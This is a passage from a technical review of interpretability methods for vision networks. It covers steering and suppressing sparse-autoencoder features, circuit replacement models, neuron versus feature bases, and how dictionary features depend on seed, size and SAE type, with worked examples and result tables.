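An edit can still go wrong if the encoder makes an error. In the earlier two-channel example, a cat and a dog together gave the vector (1, 1), and the encoder wrongly detected a car at strength 3. Suppressing the car would subtract 3 × (0.6, 0.8) and leave (−0.8, −1.4), which removes the evidence for both animals.

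For their first task, Stevens and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify bird species from CLIP's representations. They selected the wing in a photograph of a blue jay and looked up the features most active there. One responded to blue feathers in other images. When they reduced this feature, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue plumage.

The second task was to label every part of a scene, using DINOv2 and a simple classifier applied to each patch. The researchers suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach photograph. The classifier then labelled the sand as "earth, ground" or "water", while the labels elsewhere barely changed. The other patches serve as a control, because an edit that simply damaged the network would probably have changed their labels too.

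In both cases, the new prediction is the one the feature's name suggests. But the researchers chose the features by hand and mainly present examples rather than a success rate. In the DINOv2 experiment, only one transformer layer and the classifier came after the edit, so the result shows little about how the network builds or uses features in earlier layers.

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* measured the effects numerically and found them much smaller. The network, a convolutional classifier, recognised 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. The study picked eight readable SAE features, such as landing gear and fuselage windows, and tested each on the 50 patches that activated it most.

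| Change to the image or network | Average fall in the correct class's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the area around the feature's patch | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur an area around a random patch | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Suppress the feature at every position | 0.098 | 0% |
| Suppress a random feature at every position | 0.000 | 0% |

The features therefore marked image areas that mattered to the classifier, but removing a single feature hardly affected it. The study suggests that the classifier combines evidence from several features and positions. Blurring also removes much more than one feature, since the blurred area can cover nine of the image's 49 positions.

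The random-feature control is weaker than it looks because most SAE features are inactive on any given image, and suppressing an inactive feature changes nothing. A stronger control would suppress another feature that was equally active on the same image. The study didn't remove any channels, so it doesn't show that they would do better either.

### Naming a feature by its effect

Steering can also help researchers name a feature. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, the researchers input a blank image, add the feature's direction to the activation vector at every position, and have the language model describe the image. Any recognisable content in the description should come from the added direction, although the language model may also guess.

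Each name was tested by giving it to an image generator. The score is the probability that a generated picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does, so 0.5 is chance. In a middle layer of the vision network used by Gemma 3, names from steering scored 0.675. Names from top-activating images scored 0.791 when heatmaps showed where the feature was active. Steering the feature while also showing the language model these images raised the score to 0.838. Random directions did much worse than real features, so the names didn't come from the prompt alone.

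Steering was worse on its own but avoided one common mistake. If the photographs that activate a "branches" feature often contain birds, a language model may name the feature after the birds. With a second model, InternVL3, naming from heatmaps mislabeled a background feature as an animal in 125 cases, while naming from steering never did. This rate is probably not typical, since the researchers examined only the 300 features for which the two methods' scores on another measure differed most.

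Top-activating images show what makes a feature active, while steering shows how its direction affects later processing. Steering a feature on a blank image can have a clear effect at a strength that never occurs in photographs. Because steering needs only a direction, it could also be used to name individual neurons, which would make a useful comparison.

### Replacing a vision transformer's computation with features

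Changing one feature doesn't explain how it became active. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025) links features across layers to explain a whole decision. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of every layer in CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised vision transformer, then described 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total. Features in early layers mostly responded to colours and lines, and those in later layers to objects and their parts.

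Their replacement model is a graph. Each node is a feature or a layer's reconstruction error, and each edge links nodes in neighbouring layers. They average each feature over all patches and leave out the attention and MLP blocks, which keeps the graph small. The importance of an edge from feature *u* to feature *v* is

*I*(*u* → *v*) = (∂*m*/∂*v*) · (∂*v*/∂*u*) · (*u* − *u*₀),

where *u*₀ is the median activation of *u* and *m* is the class score minus the average score of all classes. The formula estimates how far *u*'s departure from its median affects the class score through *v*. To find a circuit, the researchers select the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before with the strongest edges to those, and so on back to the first layer.

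They measured how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour with

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(full) − *m*(empty)).

Faithfulness is 75% if the full model gives the class a score of 10, an empty circuit gives it 2, and the chosen circuit gives it 8. The table shows average faithfulness over circuits of different sizes, tested on 1,500 ImageNet images. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the researchers also tested a correction for the noise.

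| Units in the circuit | Supervised transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Selected neurons, original gradients | 26.3% | 26.7% | 30.2% |
| Selected neurons, corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected features, original gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Selected features, corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

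Features did much better than neurons in all three networks. To check the links inside a circuit, the researchers removed its features in one layer and measured the activity of its features in later layers. That activity fell by about 54% on average, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The "neurons" appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, which are again a weak baseline, so the result may not hold for the hidden neurons of the MLP blocks. A feature circuit can also include the reconstruction error as a node, which helps reproduce the output without explaining anything to a reader.

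The circuits that people read have only three features per layer. In the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, early features respond to the color green, features for round shapes appear by layer 6, and a feature specific to Granny Smiths appears in layer 9. The faithfulness scores average over many circuit sizes, so they don't measure how accurate this particular circuit is.

The features also included curve detectors in the second layer, each with a preferred angle. Together they covered the full circle, as the channels of InceptionV1 nearly did. Other features responded to position. Early ones were active in particular rows, columns or patches, while the activity of later ones was more spread out, probably because attention had mixed information between patches. In one circuit, features for precise positions combined into one for a broader area, which helped activate a feature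 for the left side of an object. This circuit also included a reconstruction error, so the explanation is incomplete.

In a practical test, researchers removed features that represented misleading evidence. For example, freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti, and the circuit for "freight car" contained a graffiti feature. The researchers found such features in seven classes, using one image per class, and measured how well the network distinguished images of the real object from images of the misleading evidence alone. Removing the features raised this score from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. An existing method that analyses all of a class's training images scored 0.917. This is better evidence than a single edited photograph, because removing features found in one image per class improved results on other images.

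### The case for neurons

Results from language models suggest that neurons often lose such comparisons because researchers choose the wrong ones. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, presented at ICML, compared circuits in Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". For circuits of different sizes, they measured two things:

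- **Faithfulness:** how much of the preference for the correct verb remains when every unit outside the circuit has its average value.
- **Completeness:** how much of that preference remains when the units in the circuit have their average values instead. A lower number is better, because a complete circuit leaves nothing important outside it.

Earlier studies often used the coordinates of the MLP block's output as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden neurons inside the block, where the non-linearity acts, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE features still had a small advantage over these neurons.

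RelP, a better way of estimating importance, closed the gap. It treats each non-linear step as a fixed multiplication for the given input, so gradients pass through it more cleanly. With RelP, about 200 hidden neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The researchers concluded that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features, meaning that a circuit needs about as few neurons as it would SAE features.

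Some of these neurons also had recognisable roles. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found six groups of neurons, including groups for "Texas" and for naming a capital. Five of the six changed the model's top answer when steered. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, led the model to name the capital of a different state. But they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

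Shabalin and Piotrowski compared learned features with neurons in 13 transcoders and found that many features closely matched a single neuron, both in what activated them and in what they added to the output. In late layers, these features often accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. They were also the most likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder.

But the dictionaries could separate things that neurons could not. In a search for units that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron's almost never did. Neurons were about as readable as features at their highest activations, but less readable across their whole activation range.

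Nobody appears to have repeated Arora and colleagues' comparison in a vision network, but the results for vision transformers give some reason to try. Correcting the gradients raised the faithfulness of neuron circuits in the supervised transformer by 35 points, compared with 20 for feature circuits. Those neurons were probably the less suitable kind, and hidden neurons might do better still. The language-model result may not carry over, however. Llama's MLP blocks multiply two sets of hidden values together, which Arora and colleagues think may encourage sparsity, and many vision transformers have simpler blocks.

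### Splitting a channel by what caused it

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, keep the channel but give it several meanings, depending on which earlier channels activated it. For channel *k* and each channel *i* in the layer below, they calculate

*R*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ · ∂*a*ₖ/∂*a*ᵢ,

which is gradient times input with channel *k* as the output. This gives one list of contributions per image. They calculate these lists for the 100 images that activate the channel most, then sort them into a chosen number of groups. Each group becomes a "virtual neuron", and a new image belongs to the group whose average list is closest to its own.

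Suppose a channel adds the values of a "whiskers" channel and a "headlights" channel and ignores a "sky" channel. A cat under a clear sky has the activations (2, 0, 3), and a cat indoors has (2, 0, 0). Both have the contributions (2, 0, 0), because sky doesn't affect the channel. A car has the contributions (0, 2, 0), so it goes into a different group. If we compared activations instead, the two cats would be further apart than the indoor cat and a car without sky.

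Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on the last layer before the classifier in three ResNets. In ResNet50, PURE separated the lipstick images from the boar images that activate the same channel. The researchers used CLIP to measure how similar the images in each group were, and found PURE's groups more distinct than those from an earlier method that sorts by activation. They did not test the groups on people.

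PURE needs no dictionary and leaves no reconstruction error, but it can split channels that have only one meaning. The researcher chooses the number of groups, so even a channel for a single texture gets at least two. A multifaceted channel, such as one for dog heads facing either way, would probably split too. PURE also forms the groups only from the images that activate the channel most strongly, so it can miss a second concept at lower activations. The virtual neurons share one value and one set of outgoing weights, so PURE explains why the channel was active but not what the next layer does with it.

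### Reading the weights between units

Researchers can read the weight between two channels directly from a convolutional network, and it is the same for every image. "Curve Circuits" relies on this for its hand-written curve circuit. But if both channels are polysemantic, the weight doesn't show which of their meanings it connects.

Dictionary features have clearer meanings than channels, but no single weight connects a feature in one layer to a feature in the next. Suppose a feature rises by 1, which raises two channels in the next layer by 0.6 and 0.8 before the ReLU. A feature in that layer has an encoder weight of 0.5 for each of these channels. If both channels are active, the later feature's score rises by 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. If the ReLU keeps the second channel at zero, the score rises by only 0.3. Because the connection depends on which channels are active, researchers have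 to estimate it for each image or average it over many.

In a vision transformer, an edge between two features may reflect little computation, because the residual stream carries information forward unless a block changes it. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that many strongly linked features had similar directions. An edge between such features may only show that "green" was still present one layer later. When an edge does reflect a change, the replacement model doesn't show which attention or MLP block made it.

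Arora and colleagues' connections between hidden neurons are closer to the steps the network computes, because they can separate a neuron's direct effect from its effects through other MLP blocks. These connections also depend on the input, because attention depends on it. Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness, so using neurons doesn't by itself make a circuit small enough to read.

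Transcoders may describe computation better than SAEs do, because they model what a block does to its input. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared the two in a transformer designed so that the true units of its MLP blocks were known. On average, the transcoder's directions were 52.6% more similar to the true ones than the SAE's were. Researchers can't run this check on a vision transformer, whose true units are unknown, but they could train transcoders on its MLP blocks and compare the resulting circuits with circuits of hidden neurons.

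## How far dictionary features depend on the method that finds them

Everyone who studies mixed3b:379 in InceptionV1 studies the same channel. Dictionary features, however, come from a second round of training, and repeating that training with a different random seed, more features or another type of SAE may produce different features from the same network. The more the features differ, the harder it is to tell which ones reflect the network rather than the method.

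### Changing only the random numbers

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how much the seed matters for SAEs trained on language models. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the same order, and only the seeds differed.

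An SAE's features have no meaningful order, so the researchers had to pair features across dictionaries before comparing them. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. For directions of length 1, the similarity is the dot product. Suppose one dictionary has the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other has (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Pairing them in that order gives similarities of 0 and 0.8, an average of 0.4. Swapping them gives 0.6 and 1, an average of 0.8, so the algorithm selects the second pairing.

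Paulo and Belrose ran the algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. In Pythia, only 42% of the features met this standard. The similarities fell into a high group and a low group, so a slightly different cut-off would probably not change this figure much. In Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30%.

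The share of features without a match fell only slowly as the researchers trained more SAEs. With nine SAEs, each trained from a different seed, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight. The trend suggested that some features would remain unique to one SAE no matter how many more the researchers trained.

Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and seemed to respond to short groups of characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only that SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for such citations. Failing to find a feature in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the concept.

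The percentages also depend on the settings. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier work on GPT-2, another language model, found more than 90% of features in common between seeds, using smaller ReLU SAEs. Their own 30% and 42% therefore shouldn't be read as a general rate for SAEs.

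Vision dictionaries have the same problem. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2's activations four times, changing only the seed. They paired the directions in the same way and found an average similarity of about 0.5. The trend was similar when they changed 5% or 10% of the training data. In one comparison, the second most important feature for the class "rabbit" had no good match in another run (similarity 0.58). An explanation of why the network recognises a rabbit could therefore differ between runs, even for the same network and photograph.

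Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that an average cosine similarity of 0.5 between matched features means half the features recur and half are new. But the average would also be 0.5 if every feature were 60 degrees from its match. Paulo and Belrose found one group of features with high similarity and another with low similarity, which makes Fel and colleagues' interpretation plausible, although this evidence comes from language models.

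### Dictionary size and split features

A researcher also has to choose the number of features. In a larger dictionary, one general feature may be replaced by several specific ones, an effect called feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one has features for terriers, spaniels and hounds. Both descriptions can be accurate, so the data don't determine how many dog features the network has. This is one reason Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes.

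A dictionary can also split a concept into parts. Klotz and colleagues suggest that an SAE might represent "striped belly" with one feature for stripes and another for the belly. They tested how many features a human concept needs by allowing up to 20 for each of 312 bird attributes. Half of the attributes used five or fewer, and very few used more than ten. In that dictionary, a human concept often corresponds to a small group of features.

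Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat both concepts and features as sets of examples. The concept "tench", a kind of fish, is the set of tench images, and a feature is the set of images that activate it. They compare the two with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision *P* is the share of the activating images that show the concept, and recall *R* is the share of the concept's images that activate the feature:

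F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If a feature is active on 100 images, 60 of which show a tench, and the collection has 120 tench images, then *P* is 0.6, *R* is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.55.

Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on DINOv3's vectors for images from ten ImageNet classes. In one ReLU SAE, the best single feature for "tench" had an F1 of 0.446. Requiring five features to be active together raised the score to 0.768, because each extra feature excluded some non-tench images. Extra features could also exclude some tench images, so adding more eventually stopped helping.

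Larger ReLU SAEs tended to need fewer features per class, with a rank correlation of −0.68 between dictionary size and number of features. Of the 15 concepts (ten image classes and five text classes), 12 reached their best score with a single TopK feature. Whether a concept has its own feature therefore depends partly on the size and type of the SAE.

### Absorption and sparsity

Feature absorption is usually described as a specific feature taking over part of a general one, as when the "bird" feature does not activate on sparrows. Zhang and colleagues found a less clear-cut pattern in SAEs trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B.

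One feature responded roughly to an "s" near the start of a token, but missed 682 tokens that begin with "s". A feature for the fragment "st" was active on 306 of them. It also responded to "estanding", which begins with "e", so the two features overlap, but neither is a special case of the other. Nearly all the absorbing features in the study overlapped in this way, and about half of the tokens that activated them began with another letter.

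Sparsity also changed how general and specific features were related. In the sparser SAEs, a general feature was active on 41% of the tokens that activated a more specific one. This rose to 91% and then 99% as the SAEs allowed more features to be active at once. Researchers would describe the low overlap as absorption and the high overlap as a hierarchy, although the language model was the same. These figures come from spelling, where exact rules determine which tokens belong to a category. Categories such as "bird" and "sparrow" are also nested, but absorption could be more or less common in vision networks.

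### What each type of SAE can find

The type of SAE also limits which concepts a feature can match. A ReLU feature is active when a weighted sum of the channels exceeds a threshold, so the vectors that activate it all lie on one side of a flat boundary. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a feature can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from everything else. The earlier two-channel example did not meet this condition, because the car's vector lay between the vectors for a cat, a dog and both together.

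JumpReLU features also have flat boundaries. A TopK SAE keeps only the most strongly activated features for each vector, so whether one feature is active depends on the others, and the regions where features are active can have more flexible shapes. But it keeps the same number of features for every vector, which amounts to assuming that all concepts are about equally complex.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on artificial data in which each cluster of points stood for a concept. ReLU and JumpReLU features matched a cluster perfectly when a flat boundary could separate it from the others, but their F1 scores never exceeded 0.5 on a cluster that no flat boundary could separate.

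A second dataset had five clusters that varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. The TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when *k*, the number of active features, was greater than the cluster's number of dimensions, so a *k* that suited the simplest cluster was far too small for the most complex one.

The researchers designed another SAE, SpaDE, to avoid both problems. It measures the distance from an activation vector to one learned point per feature. The features with the nearest points share a total activation of 1 and the rest get zero, so the number of active features can vary. SpaDE matched both the easy and the difficult cluster perfectly. On DINOv2's activations for ten ImageNet classes, its best features had an F1 of 1 for a few classes, including tench and French horn.

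SpaDE also assumes that concepts lie at a distance from one another. The ten classes in the tests suit this assumption well because they are quite different. The tests also treated the concepts as mutually exclusive, but a photograph can contain a dog, grass and a fence at once. Hindupur and colleagues argue that no SAE is neutral, because its design helps determine which concepts it can find, and they don't claim that SpaDE is the best choice in general.

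### Tying the dictionary to real activations

An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere, and many different sets of directions give a similarly low loss. The seed helps decide which set training finds. An archetypal SAE, the method that Fel and colleagues propose to reduce this dependence, builds each direction from real activation vectors *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

*d* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

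where the weights *w* are zero or positive and add up to 1. Each direction is therefore a weighted average of vectors that the network has produced. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull of the data. The encoder doesn't change, so researchers can add this constraint to a TopK or JumpReLU SAE.

Suppose the data contain only the vectors for a cat face at (1, 0), a dog head at (0, 1), and a car front at (0.6, 0.8). Their convex hull is the triangle with these corners. It excludes directions such as (0.8, −0.6), which no image could produce.

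In Fel and colleagues' tests, older dictionary methods, such as variants of NMF, gave more stable results than ordinary SAEs but reconstructed activations less accurately. The archetypal SAE was about as stable as these older methods. A relaxed version, which lets directions move slightly outside the convex hull, kept this stability and reconstructed activations about as accurately as ordinary SAEs.

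Stable directions can still be wrong. In the example, the triangle includes (0.5, 0.5), an even mixture of cat and dog that is neither feature. The constraint can also exclude a true feature. If the direction for "cat" is (1, 0) and the direction for "grass" is (0, 1), but every cat in the data appears with at least half as much grass, then no average of the data vectors points along (1, 0). The archetypal SAE therefore can't learn "cat" separately from "grass", and the relaxed version may not move far enough to reach it.

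Fel and colleagues also tested whether the dictionaries recovered known answers. One test compared the learned directions with the directions a classifier uses for its classes, and another used synthetic images that combined several objects. The relaxed archetypal SAEs gave more structured results in both. These results are better evidence for the features than stability alone, though Klotz and colleagues caution that the synthetic scenes are visually simple.

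### Baselines that have learned little

Good reconstruction and clear labels are persuasive only if a dictionary with random directions would do worse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this by training SAEs with either the encoder or the decoder frozen. It used tests from SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for language models. One test replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

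The partly frozen SAEs did modestly worse than fully trained ones. A version that allowed small adjustments to the decoder's directions did nearly as well as fully trained ReLU SAEs, and sometimes better. In another test, which used five features to predict a property of the text, the frozen SAEs did 3% to 8% worse.

The trained features may still be meaningful, since a test can be so easy that random features also score well. In a dictionary with thousands of features, some random directions will correlate with a given property by chance. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

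Heap and co-workers varied the network instead, training SAEs on transformers with random weights and finding interpretable features (*Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*, 2025). Such a transformer hasn't learned any concepts, so these features must reflect patterns in the input or the SAE's own training. A feature from a trained network could be easy to label for the same reason. Researchers can check for this by training an SAE on a copy of the network with random weights and comparing the labels.

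### Changing one thing in the image

Klotz and colleagues tested which measures distinguish a trained vision SAE from an untrained one. The Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar a unit's activating images are, barely changed, even when they replaced the features with random activations. A measure of whether similar images stay close together in the SAE's code was higher for an untrained SAE than for the trained ones. Their own score for how well features match human labels was clearly lower for the untrained SAE.

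Pairs of images that differ in one attribute give a stricter test. An image generator made the bird pairs, and it made the scene pairs by removing one kind of object from everyday scenes. After a classifier and people checked them, 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs remained.

The score for these pairs is

Δ_add − Δ_rem,

where Δ_add is the change in how often the features for the added attribute are active, and Δ_rem is the same for the attribute that the edit removed. Suppose the edits turn plain bellies into striped ones. If the "striped" features become active in 70% of the images instead of 20%, Δ_add is 0.5. If the "plain" features fall from 70% to 40%, Δ_rem is −0.3. The score is then 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. For untrained SAEs and random activations, it was close to zero.

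Klotz and colleagues compared dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features. For TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's vectors for the bird images, the match with human labels improved up to 2,048 features, but the score on edited images peaked at a small dictionary size and then fell sharply. The larger dictionaries had features that correlated with an attribute in ordinary photographs but didn't respond correctly when only that attribute changed.

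The best dictionary size depends on the type of SAE, the network and the images. On the same bird images, JumpReLU SAEs stayed roughly stable. With DINOv2, the decline was generally milder, and Matryoshka SAEs did best at the largest sizes. The bird collection may also be too small for large dictionaries, because BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed its test images less accurately as the dictionaries grew.

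Some of the mistakes are easy to see. The four images that most activated a feature matched to "sports ball" were all related to tennis, but one had no visible ball. The features matched to orange feathers on a bird's upper side also responded to birds that were orange underneath. Labels can be wrong too. At least one bird with a striped breast was not labeled as having one.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier for each attribute on the full activation vectors. On the bird images, these classifiers matched the labels much better than the SAE features did. The vectors therefore contain information about the attributes that the SAEs don't isolate in a few features. The classifiers had the advantage of learning from the labels, which the SAEs never saw.

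### Measures that disagree

Researchers without labels or edited images usually rely on scores computed from the dictionary and its activations. Chiaburu and colleagues compared several of these scores, along with their automatic label score, on 27 combinations of SAE, vision network and image collection. The label score measures how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from its label.

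Only three pairs of measures had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and two of those correlations had the opposite sign from the one theory predicts. For example, SAEs with fewer active features had dictionaries whose most similar directions were closer together, whereas the superposition hypothesis suggests both sparse codes and directions with little overlap. The label score and the Monosemanticity Score were not strongly correlated with each other or with any other measure.

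These results are a good reason not to rely on a single score, but they are weaker evidence about whether typical SAE features are interpretable. Many of the SAEs weren't very sparse. The ReLU SAEs had about half of their 12,288 features active on an average patch, and the TopK SAEs had about a fifth. Only the matching-pursuit SAEs, with about 100 active features, were close to what researchers usually mean by a sparse code. The measure of overlap is also fragile. It depends only on the two most similar directions, so a single near-duplicate pair is enough to give the whole dictionary a bad score.

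The user study is also weak evidence that the label score reflects human judgement. The researchers excluded five participants whose explanations were missing or very vague, which left 16, and the two features they tested, "branches" and "water", are probably easier to name than most. A better test would include features that people find confusing, to see whether their label scores are low.

In an additional experiment, Chiaburu and colleagues compared SAE features with the coordinates of DINO's activation vectors on bird images. The table shows average scores at four depths, and higher is better for both measures.

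| Layer | Label score, SAE features | Label score, coordinates | Monosemanticity, SAE features | Monosemanticity, coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.299 | 0.297 | 0.0605 | 0.0610 |
| 5 | 0.397 | 0.277 | 0.0552 | 0.0609 |
| 8 | 0.297 | 0.238 | 0.0447 | 0.0612 |
| Final | 0.349 | 0.276 | 0.0500 | 0.0602 |

The SAE features have better label scores than the coordinates but worse Monosemanticity Scores, so which unit appears more readable depends on the measure. The Monosemanticity Scores are hard to interpret here because Chiaburu and colleagues use the version of the formula that divides by the number of image pairs, which penalises rarely active features. This penalty probably also explains why the matching-pursuit SAEs, by far the sparsest, had the lowest scores of all.

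The label scores have a different weakness, because Chiaburu and colleagues had to leave out coordinates whose predicted and actual activations were all zero, including 181 in layer 2. The near tie in that layer is therefore based on the few coordinates that remained. As in earlier comparisons, the coordinates are also a weaker baseline than hidden neurons would be.

### When a concept has no natural number of features

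Some of the dependence on dictionary size may come from the concepts themselves. The angle of a curve can take any value, so there is no correct number of angles for a network to detect. As a curve turns through a full circle, the activation vector traces a closed loop, which is an example of a manifold (a smooth, continuous set of vectors). A dictionary has to cover the manifold with separate directions, and the data don't determine where one feature should end and the next begin.

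Ten evenly spaced features would each cover about 36 degrees of the loop, and twenty would each cover 18. As in the circle experiment by Michaud and colleagues, an SAE can keep lowering its loss by dividing the loop more finely. Splitting "dog" into breeds follows distinctions that people recognise, but the border between two of these curve features doesn't match any particular change in the curve.

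The stability tests may not detect such arbitrary borders. Suppose the loop is a flat circle and two SAEs each cover it with ten evenly spaced features, but one set is rotated 18 degrees from the other. Each feature then has a partner in the other SAE with a similarity of cos 18°, or about 0.95. All ten features count as shared by the 0.7 standard, even though each feature in one SAE is centred on the border between two features in the other.

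Curved manifolds may account for some of the differences between seeds. Paulo and Belrose suggest that if networks have features that aren't single directions, SAEs with different seeds might approximate them differently. According to Chiaburu and colleagues, Bhalla and co-workers argued in *Do sparse autoencoders capture concept manifolds?* (2026) for studying concept manifolds instead of individual directions. For curves, this would mean describing the whole loop and then how the features cover it. *Structuring Sparsity* took a similar approach to curve angle.

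The number of curve features in a dictionary depends partly on how many features the researcher allowed and how strong the sparsity penalty was. InceptionV1 has ten hand-labelled curve detectors in mixed3b, and a researcher can't change that number by choosing another setting, because each detector is a channel with its own ReLU and its own weights into the next layer. But a network with more channels might have had fifteen, so finding ten detectors doesn't show that curves come in ten kinds.

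The Circuits researchers also reduced the problem by explaining families of channels rather than each channel separately. Their account of one curve detector applies to the others after a rotation, so it doesn't depend much on how many there are. The borders between families are less certain. Corners and divots shade into one another on Gorton's map, so a person sorting them would have to decide where one family stops.

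Continuous concepts could also change how researchers judge polysemantic channels. Zhang and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata, one of the original curve researchers, who argued in 2026 that neurons that seem polysemantic often detect a single coherent pattern. The double-curve channel mixed3b:359 may be an example, since its two preferred angles could belong to one repeating wave.
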